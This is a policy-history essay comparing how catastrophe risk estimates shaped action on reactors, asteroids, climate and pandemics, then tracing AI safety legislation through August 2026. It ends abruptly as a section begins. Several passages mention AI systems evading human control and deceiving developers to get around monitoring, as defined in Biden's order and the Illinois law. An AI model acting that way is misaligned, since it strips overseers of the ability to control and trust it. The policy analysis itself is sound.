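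The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a reactor's core melting at one in 20,000 a year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody. It put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill at least 1,000 people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteor would. The executive summary compared reactors with fires, air crashes and hurricanes, and reactors looked by far the safest.

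The first political use of the study was largely symbolic. Joseph Hendrie (1979), the regulator's chairman, told Congress that the work had begun in 1972 as a basis for advice on the Price-Anderson Act. This law capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, and the government would pay much of that. In 1974 Congress passed a bill to extend the Act. The extension would take effect 30 days after a congressional committee had evaluated Rasmussen's study, unless Congress voted within that time to stop it. President Ford vetoed the bill because he thought this procedure was unconstitutional.

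Congress passed the extension again in 1975 without that clause. The White House file on the bill, *H.R. 8631* (Cannon, 1975), includes the committee's report, which calls a serious accident "extremely remote" and says the committee had found the same on expert advice since 1957. The committee had held this belief for 18 years, so the belief did not come from Rasmussen's study, which came out 11 days before the report. *Accidents and Bookies*, a 1977 article in the Environmental Law Reporter, nevertheless describes the extended Act as drawing support from Rasmussen's conclusions.

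Opponents also used the study. In 1977 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled for people who lived near two new plants. According to a summary by the Environmental Law Reporter, the judge had found that the study underestimated the risk of a catastrophe. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1978. Representative Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the regulator asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

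In September 1978 Lewis's panel praised the study's method but said it thought the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. On 18 January 1979 the regulator accepted these findings and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. In the statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, it said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast that month, described this as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy.

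Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and operators misled by their instruments shut off pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen this exact sequence and had studied a different make of reactor. But it had concluded that small leaks and human error were bigger dangers than the large pipe breaks engineers had mostly worried about. It had also expected the containment building to hold in most such accidents, and the one at Three Mile Island did.

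The accident does not show whether the one in 20,000 estimate was right. With roughly 65 American reactors running, it implies about a 1% chance of a meltdown in the three and a half years after the study came out. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but the accident fits well with Lewis's conclusion that the study understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

Thomas Wellock, the regulator's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that probabilistic risk assessment, as Rasmussen's approach came to be called, was "dead" for two months until the Three Mile Island accident revived it. Two official inquiries into the accident recommended using it more widely. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, found that the regulator had made no significant use of the method before the accident. By 1985 it was helping engineers find specific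 faults. For example, one utility discovered that the failure of either of two relays would disable a plant's emergency power, and quickly fixed the problem.

The 1975 study identified a total loss of electrical power as an important route to a meltdown, but the regulator did not issue a binding rule on it until 1988. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the policy statement that made probabilistic risk assessment part of the agency's general approach, lists the 1988 rule among several that used the method. The statement encourages the use of risk assessment but requires nothing of plant operators.

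The overall risk estimate therefore did little for safety. It helped to defend a law that Congress already favoured, and it embarrassed the regulator when it was discredited. The useful part was the breakdown of the risk, which showed which failures mattered most and was fairly reliable even where the total was not. After disowning the total, the regulator still let its staff use the study's estimates to compare one design or requirement with another. Six years later, the General Accounting Office similarly warned against making overall risk figures the sole or primary basis for a decision.

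### Asteroids: cheap telescopes and a false alarm

Clark Chapman, an astronomer who helped make the asteroid estimates, recounts their history in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981, but its chairman was too busy to finish the report. In 1989 Chapman and David Morrison published the workshop's main conclusions in a popular book, and Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff that June. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the main society of aerospace engineers, also lobbied Congress.

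In September 1990 a House committee directed NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. It reasoned that the chance of a large impact was extremely small but the consequences would be extremely large. The only event that prompted this was a harmless flyby in 1989, which NASA had exaggerated in a press release. This is good evidence for the feasibility view, although the committee asked for only two workshops.

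Chapman puts the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre across hitting Earth at about one in 1,000 per century. In *Nature* in 1994, he and Morrison gave odds of one in 10,000 per century for an asteroid about two kilometres across, which they thought would kill a large fraction of humanity. Such an impact would kill so many people that the average number of deaths per year is comparable with that from some ordinary natural disasters, even though no such impact has occurred in recorded history.

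Many people found the asteroid threat funny. Chapman describes a "giggle factor" that grew when Vice President Dan Quayle, already a favourite target of comedians, expressed concern about asteroids. *Science* declined to send Chapman and Morrison's paper out for review. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, published in the *Independent*, Ball asked where their "scary figures" came from, since no authenticated record existed of a meteorite killing anyone.

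The proposed remedies hurt the case for asteroid defence more than the probability estimates did. A 1992 workshop at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, attracted veterans of the US missile defence programme, including the physicist Edward Teller, who wanted to practise deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. The organisers kept journalists out, and newspapers suggested that weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Sagan and Ostro accepted that the danger from asteroids was real but thought the technology for deflecting them was more dangerous, because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

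Searching for asteroids was much less controversial. In 1992, a NASA committee led by Morrison proposed building six telescopes for $50 million and running them for 25 years at about $10 million a year. If impacts cause an average of 200 deaths a year, in line with Chapman's "hundreds", and finding three quarters of the dangerous objects would let people prevent three quarters of the deaths, the search would cost about $80,000 per life saved. Shulman and Thornley took $7 million as the lowest official American value of a life. The estimate for the search assumes that deflection would work and leaves out its cost, which would arise only if an asteroid were on its way. NASA still did very little. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for searches, but this had shrunk to less than $500,000 by the time it awarded the money in 1993.

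In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Before the impacts ended, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. The planning committee took about a year. By then the public had lost interest, Republicans had taken control of Congress, and the staff member who had done most to keep attention on the subject was no longer there. The committee proposed a ten-year search for about $60 million. NASA advised against starting it because money was short, and Congress held no hearings.

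In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened and closed within a year. The focusing event was spectacular, the remedy was cheap, and a government had asked for it, but nobody had a finished plan ready in time.

The next opportunity to change policy came from a mistaken warning. On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and others took the chance to be more than 0.1%. The astronomers withdrew the warning the next day. Two films about impacts were due that summer, and at House subcommittee hearings in May members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger. NASA already had a goal of finding 90% of the hazardous asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years, and it now promised to roughly double its spending on the search.

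That goal was an agency commitment, so it does not count as enactment. In 2005 Congress passed a binding law, named after George Brown, the congressman behind the 1990 directive, that required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA reached the older goal for kilometre-sized asteroids in about 2011 but missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin, partly because Congress had not provided enough money. In February 2013 a much smaller object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. By 2014 NASA's budget for this work was about ten times its 2009 level.

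The risk estimate shaped what NASA searched for. Some weapons scientists at Los Alamos had argued that very small objects posed the greatest danger, but Chapman and Morrison replied that these burn up in the atmosphere and that objects more than about 1.5 kilometres across were the real concern. NASA's target followed the astronomers' analysis, which comes close to direct use of an estimate in policy, though funding came only after events and a scare had made asteroids hard to ignore.

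### Climate: 99% sure of what?

On 23 June 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was warming. Washington was in a heatwave, and drought was ruining crops across much of the country.

Hansen calculated that the warming observed so far, about three times the usual year-to-year variation, had only about a 1% chance of happening by accident, which is not a risk estimate. He also said he had "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was the cause, without giving a number. The *New York Times* combined these claims on its front page the next day, reporting that scientists were 99% certain that carbon dioxide and other gases had caused the warming. Hansen also presented three forecasts of future warming, for emissions that grew quickly, grew slowly or were cut sharply. Legislators need conditional estimates like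 these, but they got much less attention than the 99% figure.

A 1989 *Science* article, "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat," reported that many other climate scientists expected warming but thought Hansen had claimed more certainty than the data allowed.

Much was already under way before the testimony, which is often described as the start of climate politics. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That careful estimate led to more research but no limits on emissions. The United Nations bodies that founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 had begun planning it in 1987. Hansen's 99% figure and the drought probably made the problem feel present rather than theoretical, which is conceptual use. It is hard to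 point to a decision that was based on the figure.

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, four years after Hansen's testimony. The treaty is binding, but it mainly requires countries to report emissions and make plans. It set rich countries a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for most rich countries and came into force in 2005, 17 years after the testimony. The United States never ratified it. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits. In 2008, Britain passed the first national law with binding long-term limits on emissions.

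The ozone treaty is a useful comparison because it dealt with another invisible danger to the atmosphere in the same years. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on binding limits in Montreal in 1987. Substitutes were within reach and a few large companies made most of the gases, whereas cutting fossil fuels meant changing how almost everyone heated their home, travelled and made things. This difference in cost explains the faster action on ozone better than any difference in the quality of the estimates. Governments also found stronger climate policies easier to pass after the cost of solar power had fallen by almost 90% in the 2010s, which fits this explanation.

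### Pandemics: years of warnings and ten days in March

In 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost the world an average of more than $60 billion a year. It recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparation. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Governments responded with some new institutions, including a fund for vaccine research, but nothing on the recommended scale.

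Britain's public register of national risks also included a probability for pandemic influenza, between one in 20 and one in two within five years. Officials concluded from a 2016 exercise simulating such a pandemic that the country's preparations were not sufficient for a severe one. The 2017 register put the toll from an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than influenza at up to 100 deaths. Officials accepted the influenza estimate, which led them to plan for that disease rather than for a coronavirus like the one that caused the 2020 pandemic.

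These warnings are the best evidence for the adoption view. They came from official bodies, included numerical estimates, and recommended measures that cost much less than the expected loss. But a credible estimate and a reasonable remedy were not enough to get the measures adopted when the danger seemed distant and nobody would notice if a minister did nothing.

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published projections of Covid-19 deaths and hospital demand under different policies. If nobody did anything, the disease would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. If governments isolated the sick and protected the old but let the virus spread among others, about 250,000 people would still die in Britain, and hospitals would need roughly eight times as many intensive care beds as they had. Only much stricter measures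 would keep demand within hospital capacity.

That evening the British government told people to avoid all unnecessary contact. It announced a lockdown on 23 March, and the regulations came into force on 26 March, ten days after the report. The White House also issued guidelines on 16 March, but they were not binding.

The report probably did not reverse British policy on its own, although journalists widely credited it with doing so. By the end of February, the government's scientific advisers were using a worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those died, or about half a million people. That figure had been available for more than two weeks without leading to a lockdown. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that by the weekend before the report appeared, officials had concluded the existing plan would fail. New data also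 showed that cases were doubling faster than the advisers had thought, and hospitals in northern Italy were visibly overwhelmed.

Ferguson gave Italy some of the credit. He told *The Times* in December 2020 that the advisers had assumed European governments could not get away with a lockdown like China's, and changed their minds when Italy imposed one. The example of another democracy shifted the Overton window. In Sweden, researchers published similar projections of tens of thousands of deaths, but the government still kept most shops and younger children's schools open.

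The report probably did contribute something, because its new information was about the effects of different policies. The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would act, which no government intended. The estimate of 250,000 assumed a policy close to Britain's plan, so ministers could compare that plan with a stricter one. Of the four cases, this is as close as any to direct use of a conditional estimate, although nobody can say how many days later the lockdown would have come without it. The 510,000 figure also became a self-defeating forecast, because the lockdown prevented the conditions it assumed.

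### Number, event or remedy

The table gives the number of years from each estimate to a binding rule, unless marked otherwise. These figures depend on which estimate is used as the starting point. For example, counting from the Charney report instead of Hansen's testimony would add nine years to the climate figures.

| Hazard | Number and source | First reaction | Trigger for action | What followed | Time from estimate |
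|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | One in 20,000 per reactor per year for a core melt; Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Cited to defend a liability law; regulator disowned the overall figure in 1979 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Blackout rule, 1988; policy statement on risk assessment, 1995 (not binding) | 13 years; 20 years |
| Asteroids | One in 10,000 per century for a two-kilometre object; Chapman and Morrison, 1994 | Jokes, suspicion of weapons scientists, small grants | Comet impacts on Jupiter, 1994; false alarm, 1998 | NASA's search goal, in place by 1998 (not binding); survey law, 2005 | 4 years; 11 years |
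| Climate | 99% confidence that warming was not chance; Hansen, 1988 | Front-page news; colleagues thought him too certain | Drought and heat of 1988 | Framework convention, 1992; Kyoto limits in force, 2005 | 4 years; 17 years |
| Pandemics | 510,000 British deaths with no action, 250,000 with partial measures; Imperial College, March 2020 | Immediate official attention | Epidemic already under way; Italy's hospitals and lockdown | British lockdown regulations, March 2020 | 10 days |

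Low cost seems to help a policy get adopted, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient in these cases. NASA put off buying telescopes even though they were cheap, and governments mostly neglected pandemic preparation even though it was cheap compared with the expected loss. Lockdown was one of the most expensive policies Britain had ever adopted in peacetime, but ministers imposed it within days because the outbreak they feared was a few weeks away and they could see it happening in Italy.

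Events explain the timing of policy better than the estimates do. In all four cases, governments did more in the months after a visible event than in the years before it. But they did little if no plan was ready, as in the year after the Jupiter impacts. Three Mile Island had a larger effect on regulation partly because Rasmussen's team had already built the method that both inquiries later recommended. Without that method, the inquiries would probably still have demanded changes, but they would have known less about which ones were needed.

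The headline numbers had the least effect on policy. The nuclear regulator disowned one, newspapers misreported another, and British advisers had already known the worst-case Covid figure for weeks. More detailed estimates had clearer effects. Engineers used the ranking of reactor failures, NASA used the size at which an asteroid becomes a global danger, and ministers could use the comparison between two Covid policies. If AI follows this pattern, a single probability of catastrophe is unlikely to change a law, but an analysis of which failures are most likely and which safeguards would stop them has a better chance.

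The four cases support a modest version of the feasibility view. Estimates and the work behind them shaped several policies and helped secure small amounts of funding before anything went wrong. But none of the cases shows a government adopting an expensive policy because of an estimate before the danger was visible.

### Why these cases may mislead

People remember these four cases because officials acted or a disaster followed. When officials ignored a warning and no disaster followed, almost no record remains, so nobody knows how many such warnings there were. The four cases therefore probably overstate how often a published estimate leads to a law.

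Historians can add to the bias by working backwards from the outcome. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the method's eventual success has given its histories a "narrative of inevitability" that hides decades of frustration. If the Three Mile Island accident had not happened, or had involved a large pipe break, Rasmussen's study might now be barely remembered, as a discredited government report.

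Some warnings led to action against disasters that never came, and these are also easy to leave out. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and American health officials feared a repeat of 1918. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the affair for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from 2% to 20% but had not given decision-makers a figure. Acting may have been reasonable at those odds, but people remember the programme as a fiasco.

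Laws can also pass without any risk estimate. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress acted within months to require drug companies to prove that their products worked. Nobody had published the probability of such a disaster beforehand. A fair test of the two views would take every prominent risk estimate from some past year, whether or not it influenced policy, and compare how governments treated those hazards with how they treated similar hazards that had no estimate. No such study seems to exist.

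The risk of an AI catastrophe is also harder to estimate in most respects than the risks from the other four hazards, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Researchers could study asteroid craters, deaths in past pandemics and temperature records. Even Rasmussen's team had data from about 200 reactor-years of American operation and a good deal of data on pumps and valves. It is unclear which of today's smaller AI failures could contribute to a catastrophe, as a faulty valve could in a reactor.

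Experts disagree much more widely about AI risk than they did about reactors or asteroids. The reactor study put the uncertainty in its estimates at a factor of five in either direction, and Lewis's panel thought even that range was too narrow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. A politician who wants to do nothing about AI can find a respected expert who agrees, which was harder with asteroids once astronomers had settled on the odds.

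AI policies differ in cost. Disclosure and audits are closer to the asteroid telescopes, so the history is fairly encouraging for them. A long pause or a ban on superintelligence is more like a limit on fossil fuels, except that the companies and countries leading the AI race expect enormous gains from winning it. The reactor regulator could also turn its lessons into rules under powers it already had, whereas a government that wanted to license AI might first have to pass a law and create an agency.

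Three Mile Island released little radiation, and everyone could learn from it. Smaller AI disasters might likewise prompt protective laws, as some of the 2026 panel's forecasters expected, but an AI system that had escaped human control might give no such warning. Even with a warning, the reactor regulator took nine years after the accident to issue its blackout rule.

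## Expert warnings and AI policy from 2023 to August 2026

Officials have left enough records of AI policymaking to check what they relied on. If risk estimates make laws feasible in the direct way campaigners hope, some should appear in speeches, bill analyses and legislative findings, yet hardly any do. Officials often cited expert warnings, but nearly always ones that contained no number.

### The warnings of 2023

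On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but did not say how likely that was. No government imposed a moratorium.

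Two days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that half of the more than 700 researchers surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI. The figure came from an AI Impacts survey, in which only 162 people had answered that question, which asked about catastrophe through human inability to control AI. Others had answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. A narrow event can't be more likely than a broad one that includes it, so the gap must come from the wording or from who answered. The press mostly repeated the higher figure.

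At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The statement gave no probability of extinction. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. A stated probability of extinction would at least have been harder to mistake for a warning about unemployment.

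Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability of extinction, which probably helped, since people who disagreed widely about the risk could sign it. But without a probability, nobody could work out from the statement how much a government should be willing to spend on reducing the risk.

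In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, reportedly opened a closed meeting on AI risk by asking the experts for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". The plan he and three colleagues published in May 2024 recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and innovation, but did not call for licensing or a pause.

### Sunak, Bletchley and two binding rules

Britain's government reacted fastest. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and in June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, but he also told listeners not to lose sleep over the danger and said some experts thought it would never happen. In a paper published with the speech, the government's science office wrote that there was not enough evidence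 to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts considered it very unlikely.

Sunak used the warning to justify learning more about AI. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said Britain would not rush to regulate. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. All of this was voluntary, so it does not count as enactment.

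The government gave a taskforce on advanced AI £100 million in April 2023, before the extinction statement, and the institute grew out of that taskforce, so the statement can't have started this work. It more likely had a conceptual use, changing what ministers thought the work was for and giving them respectable words for a fear that had sounded like science fiction a year earlier.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the same sentence in September 2023. The next year, the EU adopted its AI Act, which imposes binding duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. Its preamble lists problems with controlling the models among the risks these developers must consider. But the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and the release of ChatGPT gave negotiators a reason to add general-purpose models regardless of any warnings about extinction.

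In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It imposed a binding requirement on companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of its safety tests. The order covered, among others, models that might evade human control through deception. Biden also had influences other than the statement. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain and came away with more to worry about. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but its computing threshold remained in state law.

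### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling mass casualties or comparable harm, such as $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill used Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times what developers had used to train any model at the time. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement.

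The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, quoted the 2023 pause letter at length and that year's extinction statement in full. When Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that the bill's nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality", the analysis replied that leading academics and the industry's own leaders had publicly said otherwise, and quoted the statement again. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opened with a different letter, in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. Neither analysis gives a probability in its discussion of the danger.

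Quoting a statement to answer an opponent looks like symbolic use, but the staff may also have found it persuasive, and a bill analysis can't show whether they did. It does show that the warning was useful in an argument, because an industry lobbyist could no longer call the danger imaginary without contradicting the industry's chief executives.

The bill gives figures for the size of a model, the cost of training it and the damage it might do. For the chance of that damage, the drafters wrote "unreasonable risk" and left companies, regulators and courts to decide what was unreasonable. Wiener defended the threshold by citing test results in which current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the final text of the bill, includes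 formal findings that AI without proper human controls could help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it does not estimate how likely that is.

In a press release on the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office noted that 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and that 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. These figures match results from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which also produced the 5% median for extinction. The office chose the questions on which most researchers agreed. That was probably good politics, because 73% sounds like a consensus, while people could argue about whether a 5% median is high.

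Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill, but other experts opposed it. CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024), from the state's Chamber of Commerce, reports opposition from Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, academics at nine universities or campuses, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms AI was already causing.

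KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that prominent industry opponents of the bill, many of whom had raised safety concerns themselves, were now dismissing those concerns as science fiction. Seven companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and protect them from theft, and Wiener's office described the bill as merely turning such promises into law. Signing a warning about extinction in May 2023 evidently did not prevent a chief executive from opposing a law about that risk in August 2024.

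The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones in harmless settings. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But in public remarks shortly before the veto, he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said he couldn't solve for everything.

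### What came back in later laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to propose a better approach, and made Li, who had opposed the bill, one of its three leaders. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. It also made an expected-value argument without estimating a probability. The group was uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but argued that if they are, the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely severe.

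Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the bill to SB 1047 and the catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of", a phrase that gives no probability. The Senate first passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) records no votes against it in three Senate committees. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

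New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The version the legislature had passed in June banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul wanted a weaker law, and she signed the Act in return for amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois went a little further. The law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 was the first to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

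| Duty on large developers | SB 1047, June 2024 version (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | From 2028 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
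| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of development cost, so at least $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most of the provisions revived from SB 1047 produce information, and none could stop a company from releasing a model. California and Illinois also kept the bill's whistleblower protections, and SB 53 revived its plan for a public computing cluster.

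The table doesn't show that SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's size threshold. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the kind of test Newsom had said he objected to, so his stated reason can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 required much less of companies than the earlier bill and had the backing of a group he had appointed.

In April 2024 the Future of Life Institute told the California Senate that technology companies "should not be grading their own homework", and by June the Assembly committee had proposed mandatory audits from 2028. The proposal failed when the bill was vetoed, but it reappeared in Illinois two years later with the same start date. The Illinois auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, quoted in Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #170*, thought this still left the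 laboratories "mostly grading their own homework".

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) opens with definitions, without any findings or expert estimates before them. The definitions do show the influence of the 2023 warnings. They describe a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and such a risk can arise from a model evading its developer's control. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Few legislators had heard of this kind of deception in early 2023. But the casualty threshold is far below extinction, and the definition doesn't depend on any estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

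The evidence in the Illinois debate came from AI companies. In Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a witness from the campaign group Secure AI points out that three leading developers had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Anthropic had also said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release. Legislators can learn from such reports what a system can do now, and a company that publishes one can hardly call it speculation.

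The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Akerman thought the bill could be highly consequential because it was "intentionally modest". OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour, and OpenAI wanted the states to converge on one national standard. In Zvi's account, OpenAI's policy team began supporting the bill only once it was likely to pass.

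### Washington against the states

While the states were passing these laws, the federal government was trying to stop them. In 2025 Republicans in the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill also failed.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order in December 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, the order could not cancel state laws by itself. Through it, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that had them, and asked White House advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. The order did not deter Governors Hochul and Pritzker. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims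 to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were captive to special interests.

The Center for AI Safety judged 2025 "a year of high effort and low yield". It thought the fights over state bills had used up political capital and hardened opposition from industry and the White House. Warnings and campaigns can give opponents a reason to organise, which complicates the feasibility view, since it tends to assume that they make enactment more likely.

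By May 2026 the White House had drafted an order asking companies to share powerful models with the government up to 90 days before release. Hours before Trump was due to sign it, David Sacks, an investor and adviser who opposed regulation, called him and argued that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China. Trump postponed the order, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Press reports that Zvi collected also attributed the delay to pressure from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which both men denied.

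Trump signed a version of the order about two weeks later, with a 30-day review. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credits his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director with reviving it. Testing remains voluntary, so the order doesn't count as enactment either, though one critic thought it laid the groundwork for a licensing system. The officials who argued over it were mostly worried about China and models that are good at hacking. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of them mentioned a probability of extinction.

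The most ambitious federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, came out the same week. The draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year and have the centre license independent auditors. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would require companies to do what the auditors thought necessary. In exchange, the act would override state laws on AI development for three years.

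The bill stalled. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. Several AI safety groups also opposed it because of what the states would lose. Supporters replied that waiting for a better Congress would waste time the country might not have. The two sides mostly argued about what Congress would do next, but a conditional estimate of the risk by a given date could have helped, because how much a delay matters depends on how much of the risk falls in the next few years.

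### A request from inside the laboratories

In 2026 about 1,300 employees of the leading Western AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and chief scientists or co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jack Clark, who is a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral reporter, reproduces the statement in full in *Import AI 467*.

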